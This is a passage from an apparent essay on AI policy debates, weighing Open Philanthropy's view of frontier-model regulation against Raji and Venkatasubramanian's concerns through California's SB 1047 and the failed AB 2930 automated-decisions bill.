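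Open Philanthropy replied that rules for frontier models would burden rich companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, and spare small developers. Raji and Venkatasubramanian spoke before SB 1047 existed, so they were not judging the bill. It fits Open Philanthropy's account better than theirs in one respect, because it did not require a licence and OpenAI, Google and Meta all disliked it. The start-up founders who opposed it evidently thought it would burden them too, although few could have spent $100 million on training a model.

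Venkatasubramanian also worried that Congress might legislate on AI only once before losing interest. California's legislature had time for more than one AI law. Newsom signed more than a dozen bills on specific AI risks in the month before he vetoed SB 1047. But AB 2930, a bill on automated decisions similar to Colorado's anti-discrimination act, failed in the state senate in August 2024, the same month that SB 1047 passed. The timing doesn't show that one bill took votes from the other. But a fair test of a common front may be whether safety groups will campaign for the next bill like AB 2930 as hard as unions campaigned for SB 1047.
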